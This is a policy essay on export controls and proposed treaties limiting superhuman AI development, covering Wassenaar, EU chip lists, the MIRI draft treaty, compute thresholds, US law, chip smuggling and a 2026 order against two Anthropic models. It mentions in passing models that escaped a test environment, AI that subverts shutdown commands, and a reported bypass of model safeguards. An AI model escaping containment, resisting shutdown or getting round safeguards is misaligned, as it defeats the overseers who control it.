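After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western participants proposed controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced chips, but the proposals failed in 2022 and 2023. The National Law Review notes that a European Commission paper of January 2024 referred to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. The reports are plausible but unproven, because the discussions are confidential.

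The arrangement still worked in part. In 2025 its participants updated entries on cameras, lasers, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and deleted underwater lights that no longer had military significance. Many of the changes that reached EU law in 2026 relaxed existing limits. By contrast, the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items and does not include Russia, agreed to tighten its control on machines that make DNA by lowering the threshold from chains of 1,500 bases to chains of 500. This is only one comparison, but it fits the view that Russia's membership was the obstacle to stricter controls in Wassenaar.

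Governments that wanted those controls began to write their own. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes a Spanish list that includes quantum computers, a Dutch one for chipmaking equipment, and a Finnish one for high-performance chips such as the graphics processors used in AI. This was quick, but it produced different rules in countries that share a single market.

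The EU could not simply add the missing items to its common list. Its law allows the Commission to update the list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted under international regimes or treaties, and blocked proposals create no such commitments. The member states therefore told the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", in the words of the European Commission's 2025 regulation. All of them except Cyprus participate in the arrangement. The resulting update covered risks that the EU's members recognised but on which the regimes could not agree unanimously (University of Liège, 2025).

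The new EU-only entries have numbers in the 500s, so exporters can tell them apart from entries that the regimes agreed on. Advanced chips, for example, fall under 3A501. The first set, in November 2025, covered quantum computers and chips with a "total processing performance" (TPP) of at least 6,000. American rules define a measure of the same name as a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. By that formula, a chip performing 750 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers would score 6,000. Under the older Wassenaar measure, it would score zero if it could not handle 64-bit numbers.

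The member states accepted a second set of commitments on 15 April 2026. Mondaq (2026) reports that the Commission adopted the new list in September and that the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. The resulting Regulation 2026/2288 took effect on 20 November, about seven months after the commitments.

It also controls less powerful chips designed for data centres, those with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 6,000, if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing circuits in square millimetres, counting only circuits made with an advanced type of transistor. For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 500 square millimetres has a density of 8, so it needs a licence. If the area were 800 square millimetres, the density would be 5 and the chip would not need one. The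 rule presumably aims to stop exporters from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones that are just as advanced.

Regulation 2026/2288 also covers computers that contain these chips and more of the machinery for making them, including equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuit patterns. Exporters can send many listed items to the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and several other allies under a standing authorisation, so the controls mainly affect sales elsewhere. EU sanctions refer to the same list, so the ban on selling dual-use goods to Russia also covers the new entries, whether or not Russia blocked them in Vienna.

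The controls have spread beyond the EU. The UK introduced its own entries in 2024. According to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*, the UK is replacing them with a 500-series that mirrors the EU's. Norway bases its national list on the EU's and is likely to make the same changes. Like-minded governments have therefore aligned their rules without Russian agreement, although the first common EU entries came about three years after the failed proposals of 2022.

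Their group is closer to CoCom than to Wassenaar in membership, though its members have no veto over each other's sales. It may be enough to keep chips from a rival, but it would be a weaker basis for limiting superhuman AI everywhere, because countries outside the group would not have promised to stop building such AI.

There is little public sign that the arrangement has taken up AI. Neither its statement on the 2025 plenary nor Molnár's speech of August 2026 mentions AI. The participants planned to celebrate the arrangement's 30th anniversary at their next plenary, in Vienna in December 2026, chaired by South Korea. Any control-list entry on AI models would need the consent of all 42 participants, including Russia and the United States.

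## What would a regime that limits AI development have to contain?

Export controls apply when something crosses a border, but the case for restricting superhuman AI concerns what a laboratory builds within its own country. Governments could limit development with a regime modelled on the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which each country enforces a shared list through its own licences, but almost every part would have to work differently.

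The biggest change from export control is that states would have to restrict development at home, including their own. Wassenaar participants remain free to build whatever they like, but a development limit would achieve little if it exempted government laboratories. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI therefore opens with a promise by each state not to develop superhuman AI "by any means" and to stop anyone else in its territory from doing so. Governments have restricted domestic production by treaty before, though through arms control and environmental law rather than export control. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 that bound American companies to it. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol to ban ozone-depleting substances.

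### From exports to training runs

An entry on an export control list describes a thing, such as a laser, that an official can measure. A training run is an activity that may last for months, so an entry has to describe it by some quantity that the developer can work out before starting. An entry in the Wassenaar style, using quantities from the MIRI draft, might read:

> **Training of AI models**
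>
> a. No person may carry out a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations.
>
> b. No person may carry out a training run of more than 10²² operations without a licence.
>
> c. No person may use more than 10²³ operations to further train a model that existed before this entry took effect.
>
> *Note 1.* A "training run" is any computation that adjusts a model's weights, including fine-tuning. Successive runs on the same weights count as one run.
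>
> *Note 2.* The operation count is the number of operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.
>
> *Note 3.* The licensing authority may exempt training for a specific application, such as medical diagnosis.
>
> *Note 4.* This entry applies whether or not anyone sells, releases or exports the model.

The notes affect whether a run is banned or needs only a licence. Developers can train with numbers of different lengths, and the chip does less work on shorter ones. Suppose a run performs 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers. If two of these count as one 16-bit operation, the total is 7.5 × 10²³ and the run seems to need only a licence. Note 2, which follows the MIRI draft, uses the higher figure, so the entry bans the run. The second sentence of Note 1 stops a developer from splitting a run of 10²⁵ operations into a dozen smaller ones, each continuing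 from the last. But to apply it, officials would need the full history of a model's weights, even if the developer had downloaded them from a stranger.

The entry still omits the computing that a finished model uses when it works on a problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge early signs, starting with OpenAI's o-series models, that letting a model compute for longer at this stage can improve its results.

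Licensing would change too. When a company applies to export a laser, officials look mainly at the buyer and the intended use. A company applying to train a model will keep the product itself, and officials most need to know what the model will be able to do. Nobody can test that before training, so the MIRI draft has officials review what goes into the model. The developer submits its training code, gives officials supervised access to its data, and estimates the number of operations. It may use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both agree in writing before training starts. They could still approve a run that turned out to be dangerous, but the authority can demand copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. In this respect a training licence is better than an export licence, since an exporter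 cannot take back goods it has already delivered.

A licensing system also needs a rule for cases where officials fail to answer. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a version of the MIRI proposal that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. It treats 30 days of silence as approval, although the agency may extend the deadline as often as it likes. The version by Scher and colleagues has no such rule, so training would stop whenever an overworked inspectorate fell behind.

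Wassenaar governments tell each other about refusals because a buyer turned away in Germany may try France. A developer refused a training run might instead rent chips in another country. A refusal notice would therefore have to name the developer and describe the run, and other governments would have to honour it, which Wassenaar does not require. Such notices could also spread the knowledge that governments wanted to contain. If officials refuse a run because it uses a powerful new method, every recipient of a detailed notice learns that the method is worth trying. To prevent this, *If Anyone Builds It* proposes keeping information about declared runs inside the agency unless a run violates the treaty. Scher and colleagues would share it with the American and Chinese governments so that each could check the other.

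The exemptions would need the most rewriting. Wassenaar exempts information in the public domain and basic research, but a developer could train a prohibited model entirely from published papers. The MIRI draft instead exempts safe uses. The authority it would create could permit training for self-driving vehicles or medical technology, even above 10²⁴ operations. This would preserve much valuable work, but it would also give companies a reason to relabel their projects. A general-purpose model trained on medical textbooks is still general-purpose, so an inspector would have to decide whether a model labeled "medical" in an application really was one.

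A limit on AI development is harder to enforce than an export control because a training run doesn't have to cross a border, where customs officers could stop it. It also produces nothing to seize until it has produced weights, and by then the limit has failed. Most proposals therefore track and restrict the chips, which are large, expensive and easier to find than software. Wassenaar has no penalty for a government that breaks its promise. The MIRI draft would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and would then let countries disrupt a forbidden project by other means.

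### What the main proposals would restrict

The MIRI draft is the most detailed of these proposals. It sets a separate limit on further training because people already have copies of many large models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of them open-weight. Governments cannot recall those copies, but they could prevent large modifications because these also take many chips.

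Any linked group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be in a facility that the government had declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. At a realistic speed, an undeclared cluster of that size would need about a week to reach the licensing threshold of 10²² operations and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Governments would have 120 days to find and register the larger clusters, would update the register every 90 days, and would give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. The draft rates an H100 at 15,840 in total processing performance, a measure the EU's export rules also use. That is more than twice the level at which the EU requires an export licence for any chip.

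Under the draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but buying chipmaking equipment would require approval from the council that runs the regime. This is because a country that acquired a factory and then left the agreement could keep producing chips for much longer than the few years a purchased chip stays useful. Sellers normally could not supply either chips or equipment to countries outside the agreement.

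It also restricts research. A technical body would classify some work as "controlled", which governments would have to monitor, and some as "banned". The restricted topics include better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training across many scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is "normally a bad idea", but they think limits on computing would otherwise fail as training methods improved.

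The two versions of the draft give control to different bodies. In the version by Scher and colleagues, a council that initially consists of the United States and China makes every decision by agreement, and either member can veto the technical body. In the other version, a council of 15 states decides most questions by majority. The two-member council better reflects who makes frontier models, and neither government would accept being outvoted on its own companies. However, it lets either government block a change that the other thinks is urgent.

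*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" and cites the Wassenaar Arrangement and the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as models. The chips themselves would enforce much of the limit. Manufacturers could cap the number of operations, restrict how many chips work together, or make chips that stop unless the owner obtains a fresh licence. Registers would record who held each chip, and export controls and production quotas would limit the supply. The paper compares the system to income tax, which employers withhold from wages and auditors later check for cheating. Some of the hardware is not ready, as the paper acknowledges, and chips already sold would lack it.

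Their paper also shows how easily two sensible-looking limits can fail to work together. Its example limits are 10²⁵ operations for a training run, a figure other proposals often cite, and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. A cluster at that speed, equal to about 100,000 H100s, would reach the training limit in 28 hours, so a regulator who watched only larger clusters could miss a forbidden run that lasted a weekend. The MIRI draft sets its cluster limit more than 6,000 times lower for this reason.

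A less restrictive approach comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, who suggests four institutions:

- National regulators would first require notice of the largest training runs, then a risk assessment, and eventually their approval.
- An International AI Agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, would check that the national rules were adequate.
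- A Secure Chips Agreement would allow a country to import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its rules.
- The United States, its allies and private companies would jointly carry out frontier training at secure sites.

The chips agreement is the most useful idea here for anyone starting from Wassenaar. Export controls would still govern transfers, but the condition for a licence would be that the receiving government regulates training at home. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas every nuclear item on a comparable export list has at least six manufacturers, so the suppliers would have considerable power. They would not have that power over a country that could make its own chips, and Scher and colleagues observe that China has begun to do so. American legislators have proposed a similar condition. According to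 congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an unofficial summary, a bill that Sanders introduced in March would halt construction of large AI data centres and restrict exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

The last institution Belfield proposes, a joint project, would still build frontier AI. His scheme limits who may train the largest models and under what conditions. It might suit someone who mainly fears theft, secrecy or a race between companies, but anyone who thinks no developer could control superhuman AI would have little reason to prefer a joint project.

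Aguirre would cap the computing used both to train AI and to run it, to keep systems from becoming too powerful or too fast. A cap on running AI would cover part of the gap in the sample entry, because it would apply when a finished model computed for longer to get better results. It would also restrict ordinary use, because a popular service answers millions of harmless questions at once. Regulators would have to distinguish such a service from a single system thinking very quickly, although both might use the same number of chips. Aguirre considers systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence the most dangerous, and he wants to allow tools that lack at least one of the three.

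The Sanders–Casar bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban superintelligence. The ban would depend on what a system can do, regardless of how the developer made it. The bill's temporary pause would instead apply above 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in the MIRI draft.

### Banning a result or banning a quantity

The bill would ban AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks and AI that could disempower humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes in the first group systems that people can easily modify to reach that level. Common Dreams also lists programs that can subvert shutdown commands.

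A lawyer would object that people cannot reliably obey such a definition. Criminal law normally has to let people know before they act whether the act is a crime, and American courts strike down statutes that are too vague to do this. An executive can check in advance whether a planned run exceeds 10²⁵ operations, but can find out whether the model matches humans at a broad range of tasks only after training, when the offence is already complete. The executive would therefore risk up to 20 years in prison by relying on a forecast that specialists often get wrong.

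Even with the finished model in court, the two sides could argue about what the bill's terms meant. Aguirre asks which humans "human-level AI" refers to, and which abilities. He wrote in March 2025 that existing systems matched typical humans across a wide variety of tasks. If that counts as human-level, the bill's permanent ban would apply to products that millions of people already use. A prosecutor might likewise argue that the models that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 could subvert a shutdown command. By contrast, the test of whether a system could disempower humanity is too strict, because the only conclusive proof would be a system that had done it.

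Another problem is that the words "can easily be modified" make a company responsible for other people's inventions. Suppose a company trains a lawful model and sells it for a year, and then a stranger publishes a cheap method that greatly improves it. The model becomes unlawful although the company has done nothing new. There is a good reason for the provision, though, because without it a developer could leave out a final, easy step and claim that its model was harmless.

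The usual alternative is to prohibit something the developer can measure. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to the resulting model's abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they limit training compute instead, as Belfield does.

The MIRI draft also keeps an outcome definition and links it to the computing limits with a legal presumption. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and provides that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence. A prosecutor would have to prove only the number of operations. This is sensible, because the definition states the law's purpose and the number of operations determines who has broken it. The presumption does not help with a developer who stays below the limits and discovers a way to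 build superhuman AI with far less computing. The general ban would still apply to that developer, but it would face every objection to defining a crime by its outcome.

Lawmakers could also define the offence by intention. The international protocol on blinding laser weapons prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and prosecutors are used to proving intent. Scher and colleagues reject this model because it would not cover accidents. A company might intend to build a better programming assistant but create something much more capable.

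### A threshold that has to keep falling

A fixed compute threshold weakens as training methods improve, but nobody is sure how fast. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability. That figure, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, is an average of past progress, and some inventions have produced much larger jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. A sixfold yearly fall would require slightly less than one such invention a year, and a 60-fold fall slightly more than two. Those higher rates show how sensitive the limits are to faster progress, which might follow if AI systems took over much of the research.

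If the compute required for a capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C* / *r*ᵗ operations after *t* years. The table shows the result for a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today.

| Fall per year | Operations needed after two years | Treatment under the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Banned, but only just | 2.2 years |
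| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ | Allowed with approval | About 200 days |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²¹ | No approval or report needed | About 2 days |

The draft's ban covers this capability for a little over two years at the slowest rate, and for less than seven months at the fastest. After two years at the fastest rate, anyone with half a million dollars' worth of chips could reproduce it in about two days. Inspecting data centres would not prevent this, because the cluster would be too small to require declaration.

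These figures assume that research continues at the stated rate, which the MIRI draft's research restrictions are meant to prevent. They also cover only models as capable as those that can be trained with 10²⁵ operations today. If such models are harmless, it does not matter that training them will take less computation, and the regulator has to worry only about more capable ones. But nobody knows how capable a model must be to be dangerous, and a government that sets its limit just below the computation such a model needs today will soon find the limit too high.

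Regulators can lower the threshold as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a regular expert review, guided by broad tests of ability. When a model reached a given score with less computing than any before it, the experts would reduce the threshold. This is reasonable, but the experts can respond only to models they have been shown. If a company discovered a method that needed much less computing and told nobody, the threshold would stay the same. Under the MIRI draft, models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be evaluated, partly to look for such progress.

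Under the draft, the head of the technical body can lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the council must approve the change, and either government can veto it. A veto keeps the existing threshold, which becomes less effective each year it stays the same. The Wassenaar process would be slower still, since the EU took almost a year to put the laser changes of December 2025 into law. At a threefold reduction per year, the training compute needed for a given capability would have fallen by nearly two-thirds in that time.

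Belfield expects the compute threshold to move up instead. He describes 10²⁶ operations as the level for extra scrutiny in 2024 and says governments intend it to rise so that it affects only the few largest systems. This makes sense if the aim is to supervise whoever is at the frontier without burdening everyone else. It would not prevent a particular dangerous ability from spreading, since each increase would exempt models that had previously needed scrutiny, while better methods were making such models more capable. Legislators have to decide which of these two aims they want the threshold to serve before they write the rule for changing it.

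### What American law would allow

Mark and Scher examine how American courts would treat approval regulation, which would require advance permission for AI models, and the classification of dangerous research as secret. They consider both workable, though classification faces the harder constitutional test.

A president probably couldn't impose either without Congress. The Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a question of major economic or political importance. In 2024 it also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their powers. No agency now has explicit authority over the abilities of AI models. President Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies that the country needs, and Mark and Scher think that law is a poor basis for keeping products off the market.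 A statute like the Sanders–Casar bill could supply the authority if it spelled out the regulator's powers.

The new agency might then be too slow. Under the ordinary procedure, the White House budget office may review a proposed rule for up to 90 days, the public commonly has up to 60 days to comment, and the office may review the final version for another 90. That makes 240 days, without counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. At a rate of three times a year, the compute needed for a given capability would halve in that period, so a threshold based on current evidence would be about twice as high as intended when it took effect. At six times a year it would be more than three times too high. If the agency also wanted to send companies a new standard questionnaire, it would need separate clearance, which Mark and Scher say can take up to 208 days. (The steps they list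 add up to 268.)

Congress can remove most of these delays by exempting the agency from White House review and public comment. Existing law has exceptions for military matters and emergencies, and a 2012 survey found that agencies issued about a third of federal rules without advance notice. So slow rulemaking is a good reason to draft carefully but a weak reason not to regulate.

The constitutional protection of free speech is a more serious obstacle. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program, challenged the rule that he needed a government licence to publish it, and a federal court agreed that his code was speech. Mark and Scher conclude that the algorithms used to train AI are probably protected too, because engineers write them, discuss them and learn from them. Weights are probably not protected, because they are numbers that serve only to instruct a machine,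 and people don't read them to learn each other's ideas. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either question.

If judges did treat AI development as speech, they would regard a licence as a "prior restraint", a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. They allow some licensing of speech if the government applies clear standards, decides promptly, accepts review by a court and bears the burden of justifying a refusal. Supporters of development limits usually want the developer to prove that its model is safe, which reverses that burden. The MIRI draft would cause more trouble because an American company could lose its licence if a Chinese inspector withheld approval, and an American judge could hardly order that inspector to explain the decision.

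These safeguards are unnecessary if a rule does not depend on what the speech says. A compute threshold arguably meets this condition, because it applies equally to models trained on poetry and on chemistry. Courts would then ask whether the rule was substantially related to an important public interest. They have accepted highway safety and saving energy as important interests, so preventing a catastrophe should qualify, even if the judges thought a catastrophe unlikely. A list of permitted training techniques is harder to defend, because it distinguishes between methods that engineers write down and discuss.

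Research secrecy has one strong precedent, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act made certain information, including data on the manufacture of atomic weapons, secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if that person was a private citizen working alone. In 1979 the government sued under the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, and no higher court ruled on the judge's decision.

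The ordinary standard is much stricter. In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War and lost. It had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. By 1979 officials could point to Hiroshima and decades of bomb tests. In 2025, Mark and Scher found no comparable demonstration for AI. The government can now cite the break-ins of 2026, but they were limited and the victims recovered. A judge would also ask how a particular paper on training methods was connected to them. A treaty would not lower the standard, because the Constitution limits treaties as well as statutes.

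An American court would uphold the limit on training compute more readily than any other part of the regime, but the limit becomes ineffective unless governments also slow research that reduces the compute needed for training. A court would be most likely to strike down a ban on teaching and publishing that research. Congress could reduce the conflict by restricting what companies do, such as testing new methods on large clusters, and leaving publication alone. However, experiments on fewer than 16 H100s would remain legal under the MIRI draft's chip rules, and so would publishing the results.

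## What happened when governments applied export controls to AI?

The United States and China have both extended export controls to AI, beginning with American restrictions on chips in October 2022. Neither has capped the size of the models its own companies may train. The export controls show how companies respond to government restrictions on AI, and give some idea of how much a chip shortage slows development.

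| Measure | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | Sending advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China and some other countries | In force since October 2022, partly loosened in 2025 and 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule (US) | Exporting AI chips to most countries, and closed weights trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP | Published January 2025, never enforced, rescinded November 2026 |
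| Letter to Anthropic (US) | Giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | In force from 12 to 30 June 2026 |
| Announcement No. 48 (China) | Transferring the weights and core know-how of leading models abroad | Licensing still a draft; registration in force since 16 October 2026 |
| Remote-access rule (US) | Supplying chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies from China and certain other countries | In force since 19 November 2026, with comments open until January 2027 |

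### Chips for China

American officials justified the 2022 controls on national security grounds. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account in the Cairo Review, describes a broader aim of slowing China's progress while American companies pursued more general AI.

The rules define restricted chips by their performance, so Nvidia designed chips that fell just below the limits. The original rule covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of its H100 that exchanged data more slowly. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). In October 2023, officials removed the data-exchange criterion, which brought the H800 under the restrictions, and Nvidia then offered the much slower H20. Epoch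 AI, a research group that tracks computing, cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China in 2024. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its competing Ascend 910B chips that year.

The US government has since loosened the controls. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, which the 2022 rules had kept out of China, and has more memory. Officials still decide on each sale, so how strict the controls are now depends heavily on what they approve.

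Chinese companies have kept training large models, but on a smaller scale than they might have chosen without the controls. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports estimates that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by October 2026, and that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶. By these estimates, after four years of chip controls, the largest runs still used 20 times the amount of compute above which the MIRI draft would ban training.

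Scarcity also changed what Chinese researchers worked on. Brookings, an American think tank, describes a focus on getting better performance from limited computing, alongside a drive to produce almost every part of the chip supply chain in China. Efficient methods save money everywhere, so some of this work would have happened anyway. But any method the controls encouraged makes a compute threshold less effective, and Chinese companies often publish their methods. A policy that restricts chips but not research may therefore speed up the decline in the computing needed for a given ability.

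Hacking tests give some idea of how far open-weight Chinese models trail closed American ones. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. In one test, models had to turn 41 recent flaws in V8, a component of web browsers, into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the target program ran, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. In another test, models had to break through a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven attempts in ten.

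The testers had switched off the safeguards on the closed models, so ordinary customers would get less help from them than these results suggest. The results also don't isolate the effect of export controls. Brookings points out that Chinese companies also have less capital, and nobody knows how good their models would be with unrestricted access to chips. The comparison is consistent with export controls having slowed Chinese development, but the gap is narrowing and does not look like a lasting barrier.

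### How many chips got through

Restricted chips also reach China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing capacity equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, with a median of 660,000. The bottom of the range is close to what indictments and press investigations have documented, and the higher figures allow for undetected smuggling.

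The documented smuggled chips alone equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies a lawful supply of roughly 1.2 million chips. On that basis, smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing at the median estimate, a fifth at the low end and more than half at the high end. Even a fifth is a serious leak, but at the median, smuggling increased China's supply by only about half, so the controls could still have been a real constraint.

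An earlier estimate, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the think tank CNAS (2025), put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although two countries' trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons.

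Prosecutions show how export controls fail. *5G CATS* (2026) describes an indictment that led to the arrest of a California server dealer on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with false paperwork about who would use them. In this and similar cases, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. An export licence governs the sale of chips, but officials have little way to check what happens to them afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the rules rely on officials being able to verify who uses a chip and detect diversion through other countries, but do not provide the means to do so.

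A limit on domestic training would be easier to verify than export controls, because a government could inspect every large data centre on its own territory, while American officials cannot inspect one in Shenzhen.

### The first rule on model weights

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It added model weights to the US export control list for the first time, under a new entry, 4E091, which covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

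The rule also sorted countries into three groups for chip exports. Eighteen close allies kept easy access, countries under an American arms embargo stayed almost completely shut out, and the rest faced national caps on the computing power they could import. Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) called such caps unprecedented. The aim was to spread American AI among friendly countries without letting China obtain it through them.

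The control on weights had large exceptions. Companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries could send closed weights to most destinations without an individual licence, and the rule did not cover open-weight models, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained. An American company would therefore have needed a licence to send its closed weights to a customer in China, but could have published them for everyone, including that customer, without one.

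The rule came closest to restricting domestic training in a warning to cloud companies. Mondaq reports that officials saw a substantial risk when an American cloud company trained an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign firm and then handed over the weights, because the company could be helping to break export law. But they were concerned that the weights might leave the country, and the same company could have trained an identical model for an American customer.

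The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and formally did so in November 2026. Nobody enforced the rule, so there is no evidence of whether a control on closed weights would have kept them from spreading. The rule's figure of 10²⁶, which California also uses, now appears in China's draft controls.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. The public could use Fable, which had protections against misuse for hacking. Anthropic offered Mythos, with some of those protections removed, to a limited group. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any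 foreign national access to either model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department notify a particular company that it needs a licence because an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Neither ground required officials to publish a rule or define a technical threshold, so they named two models instead. This control took effect the same day, whereas a new Wassenaar entry can take a year to become law. However, other developers could not tell from it what would make their own models subject to control.

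The restriction applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, because the government treated giving them access as a deemed export. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

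The government did not fully explain the order in public. Bloomberg obtained the letter, and its report in News Times (2026) mentions threats of criminal and civil penalties but no reason for the restriction. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, the order reportedly came after Amazon reported a way to bypass the safeguards, which made the White House worry about Chinese access. Officials also said they had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, which the company disputes, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

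Anthropic gave a different account of the danger. It said the government had presented only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a clear process set out in statute. It warned that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt their new releases.

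The public evidence does not show which account is right. The government has not published its assessment, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing the problem as small. The accounts may be less contradictory than they look. A bypass of the safeguards could reveal only trivial flaws in one demonstration and still worry officials, because the underlying model could do much more.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but did not mention Fable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks" (the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands), according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with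 the government, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

The legal basis was doubtful. Export law controls know-how only if it relates to some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter never identified one. The department had also concluded, in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software was not an export if the customer received no code or technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the withdrawal presumably left the court with less to decide.

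Of these measures, the letter came closest to restricting work inside a laboratory. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use the company's best models, including to develop new ones. But the letter did not require the company to delete the weights or stop training, and its American staff could have kept working on a more powerful model. Such an order also would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face a month later, which involved no foreign customer.

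### China drafts its own controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which would add 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the additions as a proposal on 3 December.

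The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, roughly the number of its weights.
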